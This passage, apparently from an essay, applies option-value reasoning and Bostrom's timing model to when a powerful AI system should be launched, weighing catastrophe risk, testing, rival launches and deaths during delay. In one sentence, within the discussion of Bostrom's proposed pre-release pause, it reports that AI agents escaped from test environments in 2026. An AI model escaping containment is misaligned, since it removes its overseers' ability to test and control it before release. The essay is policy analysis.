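That example treats the decision as a single bet, but a government can often postpone an irreversible step and learn more first. Two papers from 1974 developed this idea of option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards, when people would later know more about its value. They showed that losing the option to preserve the area counts against developing it, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their average will choose irreversible projects too often.

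Suppose that launching a powerful AI system will turn out to be worth 100 with probability 0.7 and −150 otherwise. Launching now has an expected value of

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.

If a year of testing would show which outcome to expect, and benefits are worth 10 percent less when they come a year later, a planner who waited and launched only in the good case could expect

0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63.

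Waiting adds 38, because it avoids an expected loss of 45 and costs 7 in delayed benefits.

If the planner could undo a bad launch completely at a loss of 10, launching now would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 67, slightly more than waiting. In this example, waiting would be better only if undoing the mistake meant losing more than about 23, or if lock-in made undoing it impossible.

Waiting also has to teach the planner something. Suppose the test gives the right answer with probability a, whether the system is good or bad. If the planner launches only when the system passes, waiting is worth

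0.9 × (115a − 45).

Waiting is worth about 42 if the test is right 80 percent of the time, but it is worse than launching immediately if the test is right less than 63 percent of the time. A year spent on weak tests, or on none, would only delay the risk.

Even a perfect test is useless to a company that will ignore it. If the company will launch whatever the result, waiting a year is worth 0.9 × 25, or 22.5, which is less than the 25 it would get by launching now. This may be the most important way belief in inevitability changes decisions. An executive who thinks somebody will launch the system regardless may see no point in waiting for a result that couldn't change what happens.

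He could be right, since a rival might launch during the year. If a rival's launch would be no worse for him than his own, waiting is still better unless the rival is at least 94 percent likely to launch. But if he thinks a rival's launch would be worth −50 on average, perhaps because the rival is a hostile government, he should wait only if the chance of that launch is below about one in three.

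### What people lose while they wait

Delaying AI can also cause irreversible losses, because some people who die in the meantime might have lived. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, many of these people would have a reason to want it sooner.

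Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

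That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the danger over time, a better question is how long to wait. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, people have a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, and each year of research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. When the risk is 50 percent, another year of research raises the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 55 percent, which is well worth the chance of dying first. When the risk is 10 percent, another year raises the chance of a safe launch only from 90 to 91 percent, which isn't worth the wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when it has fallen to 19 percent.

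The best delay would be shorter if research were faster, but also if it were very slow. If the risk fell each year by only one percent of its current level, waiting a year would raise the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 50.5 percent, which wouldn't justify the deaths during that year. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is less than ten years.

He also argues that the timing of a delay matters, because safety research should progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He therefore often favours developing it quickly, then pausing for a few months to a few years before releasing it widely. He thinks company leaders and governments will have more control over that pause than over when the technology first becomes possible, so he treats much of the arrival date as given but not the decision to deploy. His plan depends on being able to contain the system during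 the pause, and AI agents had already escaped from test environments in 2026.

When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best plan no longer has a fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Arrow and Fisher described the same advantage, and Bostrom notes that it depends on whether decision-makers let the test results affect what they do.

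Some of the model's assumptions favour an early launch. It assumes a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which matches 40 years of remaining life, but the world's death rate is about 0.75 percent a year because most people are still young. At that rate, the best wait in the simplified example would be about nineteen years instead of nine. The right figure is somewhere in between, because people now alive will become more likely to die as they age.

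Different people would also choose different dates. Someone with a 6 percent chance of dying in the coming year would want to launch once the risk of catastrophe had fallen to 39 percent, while someone with a 0.5 percent chance would wait until it was about 5 percent. Bostrom recognises this conflict and points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch.

A more basic problem is that the model adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. The same arithmetic would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96 of every 100 people, as long as the other four lived for 1,400 years each, which few people would accept. The model also counts only people who already exist, so it gives no weight to future generations who would never be born if humanity died out. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on the specific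 numbers and says that finding the best date overall would require considering other factors too.

The harm from delay also depends on what else could save the same lives. Bostrom says that if people could foresee a treatment that slowed ageing without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait much longer, even fifty years. Weaker AI might help to find such a treatment. A new drug also needs clinical trials and factories no matter who discovers it, so a year's delay in AI would lose far fewer than 62 million lives if most of those people could not have been saved that year anyway.

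### When to plan as if arrival were certain

Many people can't affect whether superhuman AI arrives. A hospital manager deciding whether to keep training doctors to make diagnoses without AI can't realistically prevent it, so it makes sense for her to take the forecast as given, but without rounding it up to 100 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure that AI will make everyone rich within twenty years would still be unwise to stop saving for a pension, because being wrong would leave them poor in old age.

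Governments can plan for superhuman AI without giving up on preventing it, just as cities train firefighters and also inspect buildings to prevent fires. Better cybersecurity and independent testing would be useful whether superhuman AI came in 2030, in 2060 or never. Planning becomes dangerous when it makes superhuman AI more likely, as when a government prepares for a rival's system by rushing to build its own.

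A government may also be right to stop seeking a delay once it has examined the possible agreements and concluded that the chance of success is too low. But it should reconsider when circumstances change. For instance, if a rival government offered to let inspectors into its data centres, the chance of success might rise enough to make negotiating worthwhile.
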